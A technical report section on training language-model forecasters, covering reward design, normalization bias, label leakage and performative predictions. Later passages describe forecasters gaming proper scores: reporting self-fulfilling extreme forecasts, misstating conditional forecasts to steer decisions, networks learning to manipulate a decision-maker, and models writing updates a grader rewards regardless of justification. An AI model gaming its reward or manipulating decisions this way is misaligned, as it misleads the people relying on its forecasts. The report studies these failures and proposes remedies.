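Later forecasts are less noisy training targets than outcomes. In Sutton's example, a player reaches an unfamiliar position that leads to one where players are known to lose 90% of the time, and then happens to win. Learning from the outcome would make the unfamiliar position look good, while learning from the forecast for the next position would give it a 10% chance of winning, which is probably more accurate. In a simulated random walk, every method that made some use of later forecasts was more accurate than learning from outcomes alone after training on the same ten walks. The method can fail if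 the description of a position leaves out something important. For example, if players always win from the bad position when they reach it from the unfamiliar one, the 10% forecast is the wrong target.

Sutton proved that, for a simple class of models and processes, the forecasts converge on average to the true probabilities. The proof requires every sequence to end in a real outcome.

### What happens without outcomes

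Suppose Tuesday's news about an event is equally likely to be good or bad. The event has an 80% chance after good news and a 20% chance after bad news, so the honest forecast on Monday is 50%. The table compares honest forecasts with three alternatives. The last column shows how far the two Tuesday forecasts would move on average if the learner had the outcomes.

| Forecaster | Monday | Tuesday, good news | Tuesday, bad news | Average change | Average squared change | Correction from outcomes, in points |
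|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0 and 0 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | +30 and −30 |
| Always 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | −10 and −70 |
| News read backwards | 50% | 20% | 80% | 0 | 0.09 | +60 and −60 |

Without outcomes, the average change is zero for all four forecasters, so temporal-difference learning does not favor the honest one. Gögl and colleagues likewise state that any constant answer perfectly satisfies their own training penalty. Once outcomes correct Tuesday's forecasts to 80% and 20%, Monday's forecast settles at 50%.

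Penalizing the squared change is worse, because it favours a constant answer over an honest one. An honest forecast changes on Tuesday in response to the news, and a learner can reduce the penalty by ignoring that news. Gögl and colleagues avoid this by drawing two independent versions of the later information and multiplying the two resulting changes in the forecast. In the example, the product is 0.09 when both versions bring the same news and −0.09 when they differ, so honest forecasts get an average penalty of zero. For world events, however, Tuesday happens only once, so a forecaster trained this way would need a second model to make up plausible news.

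In many settings, the chain of forecasts soon ends in a real outcome. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a model to predict whether a robot will complete its task, and shows that ideal temporal-difference targets have the same average as real outcomes but less noise. *Calibrating World Action Models* (2026) proves that when the chain ends in real outcomes, the true success probability is the only stable answer. It also warns that a model learning from its own predictions on the same examples can spread its errors from one step to the next. To limit this, the paper splits the examples in two and takes the targets for each half from a predictor trained on the other.

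A question that is still open has no outcome at the end of its chain of forecasts. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026), which deals with machines that may not have failed when observation stops, either leaves out the missing outcomes or replaces them with a later prediction. In the ten-year example, suppose the model has learned from old questions that an event that hasn't happened after two years still has a one-third chance. Its later predictions then work like a correct market price, and the best opening forecast for young questions is again the true probability, 40%. But a model that treats recent questions as a separate kind has no outcomes to correct it. If it predicts 100% for every young question that is still open, its target for the opening forecast is also 100%, so its forecasts agree perfectly even though they are wrong.

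### The reward for not changing one's mind

A model that remembers yesterday's forecast has an easy way to agree with it. Suppose the training program scores the whole sequence, adding the squared change from Monday to Tuesday to the usual Brier score on the outcome. The model said 50% on Monday, and good news has raised its belief to 80%. Its best report on Tuesday minimizes

(p − 0.5)² + (p − 0.8)²,

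which gives 65%, halfway between the old forecast and the new belief. If the program scores only agreement, the best report is 50%, and the model has no reason to read the news at all.

People seem to do something similar without a formal reward. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) describes forecasters who know their best forecast but are reluctant to move far from their last one, so they compromise. Language models may start with the same habit. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave models news articles about Metaculus questions and compared the changes in their forecasts with those of the human crowd, using 1,613 question-article pairs. The models often moved in the right direction but much too little. They were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so current models may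 do better, and the crowd may have been reacting to more than that article.

Sutton's rule avoids part of the problem because it moves each forecast only towards the next one. A training program for language models can copy this by rewarding Monday's answer for being close to Tuesday's, while rewarding Tuesday's only for being close to Wednesday's or to the outcome. But Monday's answer can still influence Tuesday's if the model reads its old notes. For example, if the model writes on Monday that further research is pointless, that could make the two forecasts agree. It would be safer to take the target from a fresh copy of the model that sees the evidence but not the old forecast, though the two copies could still agree by always giving the same answer, such as 50%.

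### Experiments with language-model forecasters

The closest experiments with language models use later forecasts or updates more loosely than Sutton's method does. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Milkyway, a system that returns to the same open question several times. It compares its successive attempts, identifies what the earlier ones missed, and writes short instructions for the next attempt, without changing its weights. The instructions may cover which sources to check or when to stay uncertain, but they may not contain earlier answers, so the system can't stay consistent simply by copying answers from them.

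Wei and colleagues tested this on questions revisited from four days to one day before resolution. Scores rose by 13 to 17 points on a 100-point scale with the instructions, by 6 to 8 points with a free-form memory of the same size, and by 1 to 8 points when the system started afresh each time. The differences are large, but each comparison used only 28 or 35 questions, and three of the four used questions from the same day.

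The correct answer to one question, about a migration figure for the Chinese province of Hebei, was 4.48. The version with free-form memory gave stable but wrong forecasts, starting at 27.1 and ending at 27.3, because it kept using the wrong statistic. Milkyway started at 35.2, identified the lack of a direct source for the right statistic, and ended at 5.24. Memory alone doesn't explain the error, since the version that started afresh also finished near 27.

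Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, changed a model's weights without using outcomes. Their 35-billion-parameter model researches a question in stages and records its current probability and evidence after each one. A second language model grades each stage on 15 criteria, including whether the change in probability fits the new evidence. Keeping the old forecast is acceptable only if the research gave no reason to revise it. Inventing a fact earns the lowest possible reward.

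On 126 Polymarket questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.221. Keeping structured notes improved this to 0.193, training on examples improved it to 0.162, and training on the grader's rewards improved it to 0.147. The human forecast scored 0.134. On 229 ForecastBench questions, training on the grader's rewards improved the score from 0.192 to 0.151. A second version, trained on the same rewards with a different algorithm, scored worse, at 0.176 on ForecastBench and 0.160 on Polymarket, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

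The grader's reward is not a proper score. Chai and colleagues prove that it can replace the outcome with less noise if it is calibrated, meaning that it equals the average final reward that follows from such a stage. Nothing in the training ensures this, and a model can learn to write updates that the grader rewards whether or not they are justified. In an earlier check of 150 forecasts on 30 questions, they found that forecasts with reasoning errors were right about as often as those without. They take this as a reason not to rely on outcomes. It could equally mean that some of the errors the grader penalizes have little effect on accuracy, and only resolved questions can show which interpretation is correct.

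## Training language models on event questions

Researchers who train language models to forecast mostly use questions with known outcomes. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each question several times and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The first section described this method for models that do no research of their own. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to do the research as well. The system, AlphaBet, searches an archive of dated news, reads articles, runs calculations and gives a probability for each possible outcome. It makes 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt's score applies to everything the model wrote in it, including the search queries. Searches that tend to lead to good forecasts therefore become more common, although nobody grades them directly.

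Training with a proper score doesn't guarantee honest forecasts. Problems can arise in the update, which turns scores into changes to the model, or in the labels, the answers the program treats as correct.

### How the update can spoil a proper score

Before updating the model, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Ye and colleagues prove that, in a group of G answers, this only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, without changing its direction.

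The standard version of the algorithm, GRPO, then divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half of the model's answers are 70% and half are 80%. The reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better.

| Outcome | Reward for 70% | Reward for 80% | Difference | Difference after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (70% of the time) | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.05 in favor of 80% | 2 in favor of 80% |
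| No (30% of the time) | −0.49 | −0.64 | 0.15 in favor of 70% | 2 in favor of 70% |

Without the division, the honest answer scores better on average, because 0.3 × 0.15 is more than 0.7 × 0.05. With the division, the two differences are equal, so the answer that scores better more often, 80%, earns the higher average reward. If the model moves to 80%, the same comparison favors 90% over 80%. The rescaled reward pushes any forecast above 50% towards 100% and any forecast below 50% towards zero, much as rewarding accuracy would.

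Ye and colleagues give a general formula for large groups. If the model's evidence supports a probability q for an outcome, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome happens, the update pulls the forecast towards a probability proportional to

q / (σ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, σ is 0.025 for "yes" and 0.075 for "no", and the target is 87.5% instead of 70%. The target moves further out as the forecasts do. With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

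They also trained models with and without the division and tested them on 230 later prediction-market events. Many of these events had several possible outcomes, so their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. The untrained model scored 0.731. With a log-score reward, training without the division improved the score to 0.687, while training with it worsened the score to 0.779. The models' top choices were right about equally often. The division mainly made the forecasts too extreme, as expected from the example.

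Many training programs also penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, usually its untrained version. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the untrained model's chance of giving each answer by exp(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and the untrained model's answers form a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of ten points. If β is 0.02, the trained model's answers will center on 40%, halfway between the true chance and the untrained model's average answer. Turtel and colleagues left out both the division and the penalty for these reasons, and AlphaBet does the same.

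Limiting how bad a log score can get creates a smaller problem. If the program treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, but only for the outcome that happened, a forecaster who believes an event has less than about a 0.27% chance gets the best expected score by reporting zero. Ye and colleagues point out that this breaks the guarantee that honest forecasts score best on average, though their main training uses the Brier score, which needs no such limit. Turtel and colleagues move the whole forecast into the range from 0.1% to 99.9% before scoring it, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.2% has no reason to report zero.

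### Five proper scores as rewards

Even when the update leaves a proper score intact, the choice of score affects what a model learns in a limited time. In the comparison mentioned in the first section, Turtel and colleagues tested five strictly proper rewards and kept every other setting fixed. The rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two scores from the "beta family", which lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors count most. Errors count most near 12.5% for Beta(2,8) and near 50% for Beta(8,8). In the table, lower is better for all three scores.

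| Reward in training | Brier score | Log score | Gap between stated probability and frequency | Average answer length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |

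The scores agree on which forecast is best but differ in how much they penalize a given error. If an event has a 2% chance, correcting a forecast from 5% to 2% improves the expected Brier score by 0.0009 and the expected log score by 0.012. If it has a 50% chance, correcting 53% to 50% improves the Brier score by the same 0.0009 but the log score by only 0.002. Training on the log score therefore puts more weight on accuracy about unlikely events. Beta(8,8) weights an error near 5% about 100,000 times less than one near 50%. Only 27% of the training questions resolved "yes", so many of the right forecasts were low. This weighting probably explains why the probabilities from the model trained on Beta(8,8) matched the observed frequencies little better than the untrained model's did.

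Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to split each improvement into less bias, more information about the outcome and less random noise. The Brier-trained model gained most from information, while the log-trained model had the least noise. When they repeated the training for these two rewards with three random seeds, the small differences in overall score varied from run to run, but the contrast between information and noise remained. The rewards also led to answers of very different lengths, so the models did not all use the same amount of computation.

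### Training on resolved questions only

The simplest way to get labels is to collect past questions that have resolved. This leaves out questions that are still open and causes the logical leakage described in the first section. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster tested on it in 2025 could deduce that the answer was "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. One of the datasets in which they found such leaks contains only questions that resolved by January 2024. It includes "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", and the answer had to be "yes" because the question could not resolve to "no" until 2036.

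A model can learn a pattern in the labels during training without reasoning about it, whereas a model being tested benefits only if it notices the pattern. If every question with a deadline in the 2030s has the label "yes", training rewards the model for answering "yes" to questions with distant deadlines. Such questions might be enough to teach this even if they make up only a few percent of the training set, because their deadlines make them easy to recognize.

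Paleka and colleagues propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the time of the evaluation. This usually means that the deadline must have passed, even if the event happened early. The rule removes the leak, but it also removes most long-range questions. The loss is especially severe for language models because the question must also have opened after the model's training data ended, or the model may have memorized the outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls this parametric leakage and notes that cleaning the dataset cannot remove it. The stated training cutoff is not a safe boundary either. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 described a November 2023 meeting when told that its cutoff was November, though it might have inferred the date from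 earlier reports. They regard the model's release date as the safer limit.

A training question's horizon therefore can't be longer than the time since the model's release. AlphaBet started from a model released in July 2025 and trained on forecasts made from August 2025 to February 2026, so its horizons could not exceed about seven months. Turtel and colleagues used questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days. For a model released at the end of 2025, the first ten-year questions would become usable at the end of 2035, when few people would want to train a model that old.

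The order of training questions can also leak answers. If a model learns from one question who won an election, it has a hint when it later trains on a question about who won the primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues warn that it teaches the model to predict only over short horizons, because at each question the model has already learned what happened shortly before.

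### How a filter can do the same damage

Training sets can also favor one answer even after all the questions have resolved. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the dataset used to train AlphaBet, which contains questions from the prediction market Polymarket. To avoid trivial questions, they removed events for which the market had been nearly certain of the answer that turned out to be right. They averaged −ln(price of the right answer) over the days with enough trading and dropped events with an average below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical price above 95%.

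This filter depends on the outcome. Suppose the market gives 100 events a 3% chance throughout, and three of them happen. The filter removes the 97 that do not happen, because the market priced the right answer at 97%, and keeps the three that do. The best forecast for such events in the filtered set is then close to 100%, even though the market's 3% was correct. Removing every event priced below 5% or above 95%, whatever its outcome, would avoid this.

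This filter probably has a modest effect on AlphaBet. It and a second filter, for prices that showed little useful movement, removed 188 of the 1,965 training events that had reached that stage. A model that cannot see the price also may not be able to tell which of the remaining events had looked almost impossible. But the test events went through the same filters, so the test would not show whether a model had learned to overrate unlikely events.

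### Writing questions by machine

People who write new questions can choose deadlines that will pass before the forecasts are graded. But good questions take time to write, and a training set needs thousands. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language models with internet access do all of this work. They started from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. One set of agents proposed questions and made them precise, and another rejected those that were trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve. Of 14,073 candidates, 1,499 remained.

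The agents wrote the questions around the end of September 2025, with deadlines between 15 October and 31 December. Other agents resolved them in mid-January 2026, after every deadline had passed, so no question had to be dropped for still being open. They resolved 436 questions as "yes" and 1,058 as "no", and annulled 5. Resolving a question carefully by hand took 13 minutes on average, so the whole set would have taken about 325 hours.

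An expert checked 100 of the answers and found two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have annulled. Mistakes like these matter most for rare events. If 2% of labels are wrong in each direction, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 30% chance gets the best expected score by reporting 30.8%, but one who thinks it has a 2% chance gets the best expected score by reporting 3.9%, almost double.

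Writing the questions in advance also avoids a bias that Paleka and colleagues found in sets written afterwards. News reports cover what happened far more than what did not, so questions that a program generates from them contain clues to the answers. On one such set, weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes/no questions right. The set included the question of whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

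### Market prices as labels

Questions with deadlines far in the future need a different kind of label. In the University of Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) used the current market price as the label. Levy took the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, gave small Qwen models a short news summary for each, and rewarded forecasts for being close to the price. The reward was the average log score a forecast would get if the price were the true probability.

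In the table, this score is shown as a penalty, so lower is better.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.66 | 0.42 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | 0.62 | not trained |

All three models ended up closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Claude was a much stronger general model at the time, but unlike the three models, it had not been trained to predict prices. The models did not get their results by copying prices from the summaries, since Levy found the exact price or something close to it in only 8 of 1,024. Levy measured how close the forecasts were to prices and never compared them with outcomes, so the results show that small models can learn to imitate a market, but not whether they became better at predicting events. They probably did to some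 extent, because the prices of heavily traded questions are usually informative.

Levy also tried training on resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, with access to old versions of Wikipedia articles. Those models came to answer 50% to every question. Levy concluded that single outcomes are too noisy a signal for training at this scale, and supported this with a simulation that trained a small model in two ways on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In the first version, the reward depended on how close the model's answer was to the correct number, as if the true probability were known. In the second, the correct number was used as the percentage chance of drawing "yes" (100) rather than "no" (0), and the reward depended on how close the model's answer was to the result of the draw. After 512 problems, the first model gave the correct number 75% of the time and the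 second about 65%, slightly less than a model rewarded only for writing in the right format.

Both experiments probably understate how well training on outcomes works, because Levy divided rewards by the group's standard deviation. The division does little harm when the label is a price, since the same answer is closest to the label every time and only the size of the step changes. With random outcomes, it pushes forecasts away from the true probability and towards 0% or 100%, which could explain why the simulated outcomes did more harm than good. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted not having removed the division and wrote that this weakens the results based on outcomes. The division does not readily explain the models that answered 50% to everything, since it pushes forecasts to the extremes. Those models also had different questions and a different source of information from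 the ones trained on prices, so noise in the outcomes is only one possible cause. Turtel and colleagues and the AlphaBet team have since improved much larger models by training on outcomes alone.

### Less noise, more bias

Training a model on market prices instead of outcomes reduces variance but can add bias. Suppose many similar events each have a 30% chance, and the market prices all of them at 35%. A single outcome is either 0 or 1, so its variance as an estimate of the true chance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The price's squared error is much smaller, at 0.05² = 0.0025. But the average of n independent outcomes has a variance of 0.21/n, while the price's error stays the same however many events are included. Outcomes are therefore better training targets when there are more than 84 such events. That threshold would be 525 if the price were off by two percentage points, and 21 if it were off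 by ten.

According to the calculation, training on prices works better for small datasets and training on outcomes works better for large ones. It also shows that a model can't learn from prices about errors the whole market shares. If the market's errors were random, they would average out over many questions, and a model trained on prices could in principle become more accurate than the individual prices it learned from.

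Models may still have much to learn from market prices. On the 230 events that Ye, Wang and colleagues set aside for testing, the market had a Brier score of 0.498 (on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better). The best of the 12 models they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546 with research tools and a notebook. But these were short-term questions. For a ten-year question, a price is the only label available today, and nobody can say how large the market's error is or whether a trainer should accept that error.

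### Learning from several dates

An outcome can also provide more training signal if the model has forecast it more than once. AlphaBet forecasts each event on 3 to 10 dates, using only the news published by each date. Each forecast gets its own Brier reward when the outcome is known, and the training objective adds up these rewards.

Ye and colleagues compared training on all dates with training on one date per event. They also tried a version with memory, in which the model carries a notebook of its beliefs and evidence from one date to the next. The table gives results on the same 230 events.

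| Version | Brier score | Top choice right |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| One date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
| Several dates, with memory | 0.630 | 49.3% |
| Several dates, without memory | 0.626 | 50.5% |

Training on several dates per event helped early forecasts most. Compared with training on one date, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the event closed, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The model may have improved because it saw the same events develop, or just because it had more varied examples to train on, with 3,965 combinations of event and date instead of 1,028. Training on one date each from four times as many events would distinguish between the two explanations.

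Memory did not help, and it made each training step take 2.3 times as long. Ye and colleagues suggest that it did not help because the program rewards each forecast separately, so the model gets no reward for writing a note that improves a later forecast. An advantage of basing each reward only on the outcome is that the model gets nothing extra for sticking to its earlier forecasts, as it would if the program also rewarded agreement between them.

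To find out what the model had learned, the researchers gave different models the same fixed sets of articles. The trained model's forecasts were about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. Replacing the articles the untrained model had found with those the trained model had found improved forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Most of the gain therefore came from better turning evidence into probabilities. With no articles, the trained model was still 0.035 better, so it had also learned general habits, perhaps including how often various kinds of events happen in this dataset.

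### Does the sum favor questions that stay open?

Adding up rewards gives more weight to events that stay open longer, because they have more forecast dates. This is harmless if the program sets the dates in advance, for the same reason that Metaculus' correction to the time-averaged score works.

Forecast-Dojo chooses the forecast dates after the event has closed. The number of forecasts is the square root of the number of days from the opening until two days before the recorded close, rounded and kept between 3 and 10. Forecast-Dojo divides the period into that many equal parts and picks one day from each. An event with 16 usable days gets 4 dates and one with 100 gets 10, so forecasts are closer together in the shorter event.

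Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening shortly after its first 16 days and no chance after that. If it happens, the market closes, and the program scores 4 forecasts from those 16 days. If it doesn't, the market stays open for 100 usable days, and on average only 1.6 of the 10 dates fall within the first 16 days (ignoring a preference for days when prices moved or there was more news). The best report for those days is

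0.1 × 4 / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1.6),

or about 22%, more than double the honest 10%. Under Good Judgment Open's average it would be 41%. The square root makes the distortion smaller without removing it, and for short events the minimum of three dates brings back the full effect.

Ye and colleagues prove that their summed reward is proper, so the best forecast is the chance of the outcome given the question, the date and the evidence. The proof is correct on its own terms. But in a set built this way, the program's choice of an early date is itself evidence that the event closed early. The event happens 22% of the time among the early dates in the training set, while a live forecaster, who lacks this evidence, should say 10%.

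This argument assumes that the recorded close is the day trading actually ended. Ye, Wang and colleagues do not say so, but their description of the whole period as the event's "tradeable lifetime" suggests it. If they meant the planned deadline, the number of dates would not depend on the answer. The distortion also applies only to events that can end early with one answer and not the other. Nearly two thirds of the training events have several possible outcomes, and many of those, such as elections, presumably close at the same time whoever wins. The dataset has a second selection effect, because it leaves out events that were still open on the last day of the training period. If the recorded close is the actual one, an event with a deadline after that day is included only if it ended early.

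Choosing forecast dates from the opening date and the planned deadline would remove the first problem, and including only events whose deadlines had passed would remove the second.

### What a reward for open questions would need

None of the five rewards that Turtel and colleagues compared works on open questions. AlphaBet and Levy's models did not learn from the right-censored log score. Adapting that score to a language model would take a few changes to the usual training program.

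The model would have to write several probabilities instead of one, such as the chance that the event happens within six months, one year, two years, five years and ten years of the forecast. The program would check that these numbers never decrease. The trainer would include every question from a chosen period, resolved or not, and record either when the event happened or how long it had gone without happening. The trainer would have to set the forecast dates without looking at the outcomes. The reward would be the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the trainer had recorded, with each period ending at an age the questions had reached. The program would subtract the group's average reward from each reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

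Suppose a question asked a year ago whether an event would happen before 2036, and two answers in a group gave it a 3% and a 20% chance of happening within the first year. If the event has not happened yet, the rewards are ln 0.97 = −0.03 and ln 0.80 = −0.22, and the update favors the first answer. If the event happened during that year, the rewards are ln 0.03 = −3.5 and ln 0.20 = −1.6, and the update favors the second. A trainer who accepted only questions with expired deadlines would have to discard this question in either case.

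The answers' ten-year probabilities would not affect the reward. But the update would reinforce everything in the winning answer, including its ten-year probabilities, so these could drift as the model learned about the first year. This may be the one place where a penalty for moving away from the original model would be useful, if the trainer applied it only to the untested probabilities. The penalty would keep them near the original model's guesses, which may or may not be accurate.

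A trainer who wants to keep the usual single probability can get part of the benefit by rewriting the questions. "Will this happen before 2036?" becomes "Will this happen within a year?", and after a year the answer is known whether or not the event has happened. The trainer must rewrite all the long-range questions in the set, including those that have already resolved "yes", because rewriting only the open ones would give the short versions too many "no" answers and leave the long versions with only "yes" answers.

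## Forecasters with a stake in the outcome, the price or the date

So far, this report has assumed that forecasters only observe events and report on them. But a bank can fail because a respected forecaster predicted it would, a trader can move the price used to score their forecast, and an official can delay an announcement until after scoring. Even a forecaster without such influence may care about something other than its expected score.

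### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose the chance of an event depends on the published forecast, and equals 30% plus half of that forecast.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only honest report is 60%, because no other report matches the true chance it produces. But a forecaster gets a better score by reporting 100%, even though the true chance is then only 80%. The first section's proof assumed that the report could not change how unpredictable the event was. Here it can, and the forecaster gains more by making the event more predictable than it loses by being 20 points off. The log score favors a less extreme report of about 82%, but this is still too high, since it leads to a true chance of 71%.

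Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that no strictly proper scoring rule removes this problem in general. For every such rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is self-confirming but another forecast scores better. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming, leaving aside forecasts of 0% and 100%.

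A forecaster with little influence on the outcome will still report almost honestly. For the Brier score on yes/no questions, their bound implies that if a ten-point rise in the forecast moves the true chance by at most one point, the report that scores best is at most five points off. The forecaster has much more influence in one of their examples, where a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecast 10%, 60% or 90%, the chance of a run would match the forecast. Under their formula for how readers respond, the AI gets its best Brier score by predicting a run with certainty, which makes one about 95% likely.

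For yes/no questions, some scoring rules can bring the forecaster's best report as close to self-confirming as the grader likes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any such rule must penalize the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others, and that no such rule exists for questions with three or more outcomes.

Ordinary training avoids part of the problem, because a model that learns from past questions can't affect their answers. Retraining on new outcomes can also lead to honest forecasts if each round treats the observed frequency as fixed. In the example, the model first forecasts 50%, and the event happens 55% of the time. After retraining, it forecasts 55%, the frequency rises to 57.5%, and further rounds bring both closer to 60%. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, conjectures that a model might still come to exploit its influence. It might search for the answer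 with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever of several versions scored best after release.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is for the organizer to hide a few forecasts, chosen at random, and score only those, so that nobody can act on a scored forecast. The forecaster then gains nothing from influencing readers. But its best report is now the chance of the event if no forecast is published. If that chance is 45% and publishing a 45% forecast raises it to 52.5%, the best report is still 45%. The organizer also has to do without the hidden forecasts, and if only one in a hundred is hidden, training on them takes a hundred times as many questions.

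Sometimes no honest forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a wave of COVID-19 cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes, so every forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by giving two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Both can be right, because the forecast affects cases only through the policy.

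Conditional forecasts, however, give forecasters a new reason to misreport. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A decision-maker wants a good result and will choose whichever of two actions has the higher forecast. The first action has a 50% chance of success and the second has 25%. If the forecaster reports honestly, the decision-maker chooses the first action, and the forecaster's expected log score is 0.69, where lower is better. If the forecaster claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses the second, whose likely failure is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to 0.56. Nobody tests the false claim because the first action is never taken. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores fail in this way in general, even when a correct conditional forecast exists.

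Hudson's solution is to grade each forecaster on its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision toward something predictable, because that helps its rivals as much as itself. Hudson proves that with at least two forecasters and a suitable rule for choosing between actions, the decision-maker always takes the best action and gets an honest forecast for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one can achieve that result.

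The same idea works in the first example, which has no decision-maker. If two forecasters publish and readers respond to the average of their forecasts, each gets the best relative score by reporting 60%, whatever the other reports.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson's experiments used small networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. When networks were trained on an ordinary score and the training signal included their influence on the choice, they became more accurate about the chosen action and less accurate about the others. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Zero-sum training raised accuracy for all actions, and the results kept improving. It also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate.

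Another remedy is to grade only the gap between the forecast and the event's probability after the forecast has influenced it, and ignore how unpredictable the event is. Boeken and colleagues prove that this rewards correct forecasts if the grader has an unbiased estimate of the gap. For the Brier score, two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ that follow the same forecast p provide such an estimate, because (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages to the squared gap. A hospital that uses one forecast for many similar patients has such pairs, but an election has only one outcome.

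### Moving the price

A forecaster can improve its score by trading if open questions are scored against the market price. Suppose a system reports 30% when the price is 20%, which gives a penalty of 0.0100. If its owner buys enough to push the price to 25% just before grading, the penalty falls to 0.0025.

Subtracting the market's score, as ForecastBench now does, creates the opposite temptation, to push the market price away from the forecast. If the correct price is 30% and someone pushes it to 25% on the day the benchmark records it, a forecaster who reports 30% will beat the market by 0.0025 on average. Neither trick requires knowing anything about the event beyond the old price.

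Trades meant to manipulate a price can be cheap and have lasting effects. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, which then used a play currency that users could convert into charitable donations. They randomly assigned each market to have its price raised five points, lowered five points or left alone, skipping any market where moving the price would have cost more than 200 units of the currency, worth $2. The trades opened a ten-point gap between the raised and lowered markets, which closed slowly, as the table shows.

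| Time since the trades | Gap between raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Chance decided which prices rose, so news can't explain the gap. Automated traders do much of the trading on Manifold and look for mispriced markets, but they did not undo the changes. Rasooly and Rozzi attribute this to people treating a price as evidence, so that a trader who sees it rise may conclude that somebody else has information about the outcome. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders and more comments, and where Metaculus had a forecast on the same question. A follow-up study of markets where users could exchange the currency for dollars gave broadly similar results.

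These were mostly small pushes in small markets, which had 27 traders on average. When the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and then cancelled them, the effect disappeared within about 20 minutes. Large election markets may be more like racetracks than like Manifold in this respect. But Paleka and colleagues list Manifold as a source of ForecastBench's questions, and a benchmark that needs prices on many obscure questions will often have to use thin markets.

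A manipulator can also feed the market false information. Sempere and Lawsen describe a 2017 poll from an unknown outfit, Delphi Analytica, that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 to 63 cents before ending the day at 70. Whoever was behind the poll may have intended a prank rather than a profit.

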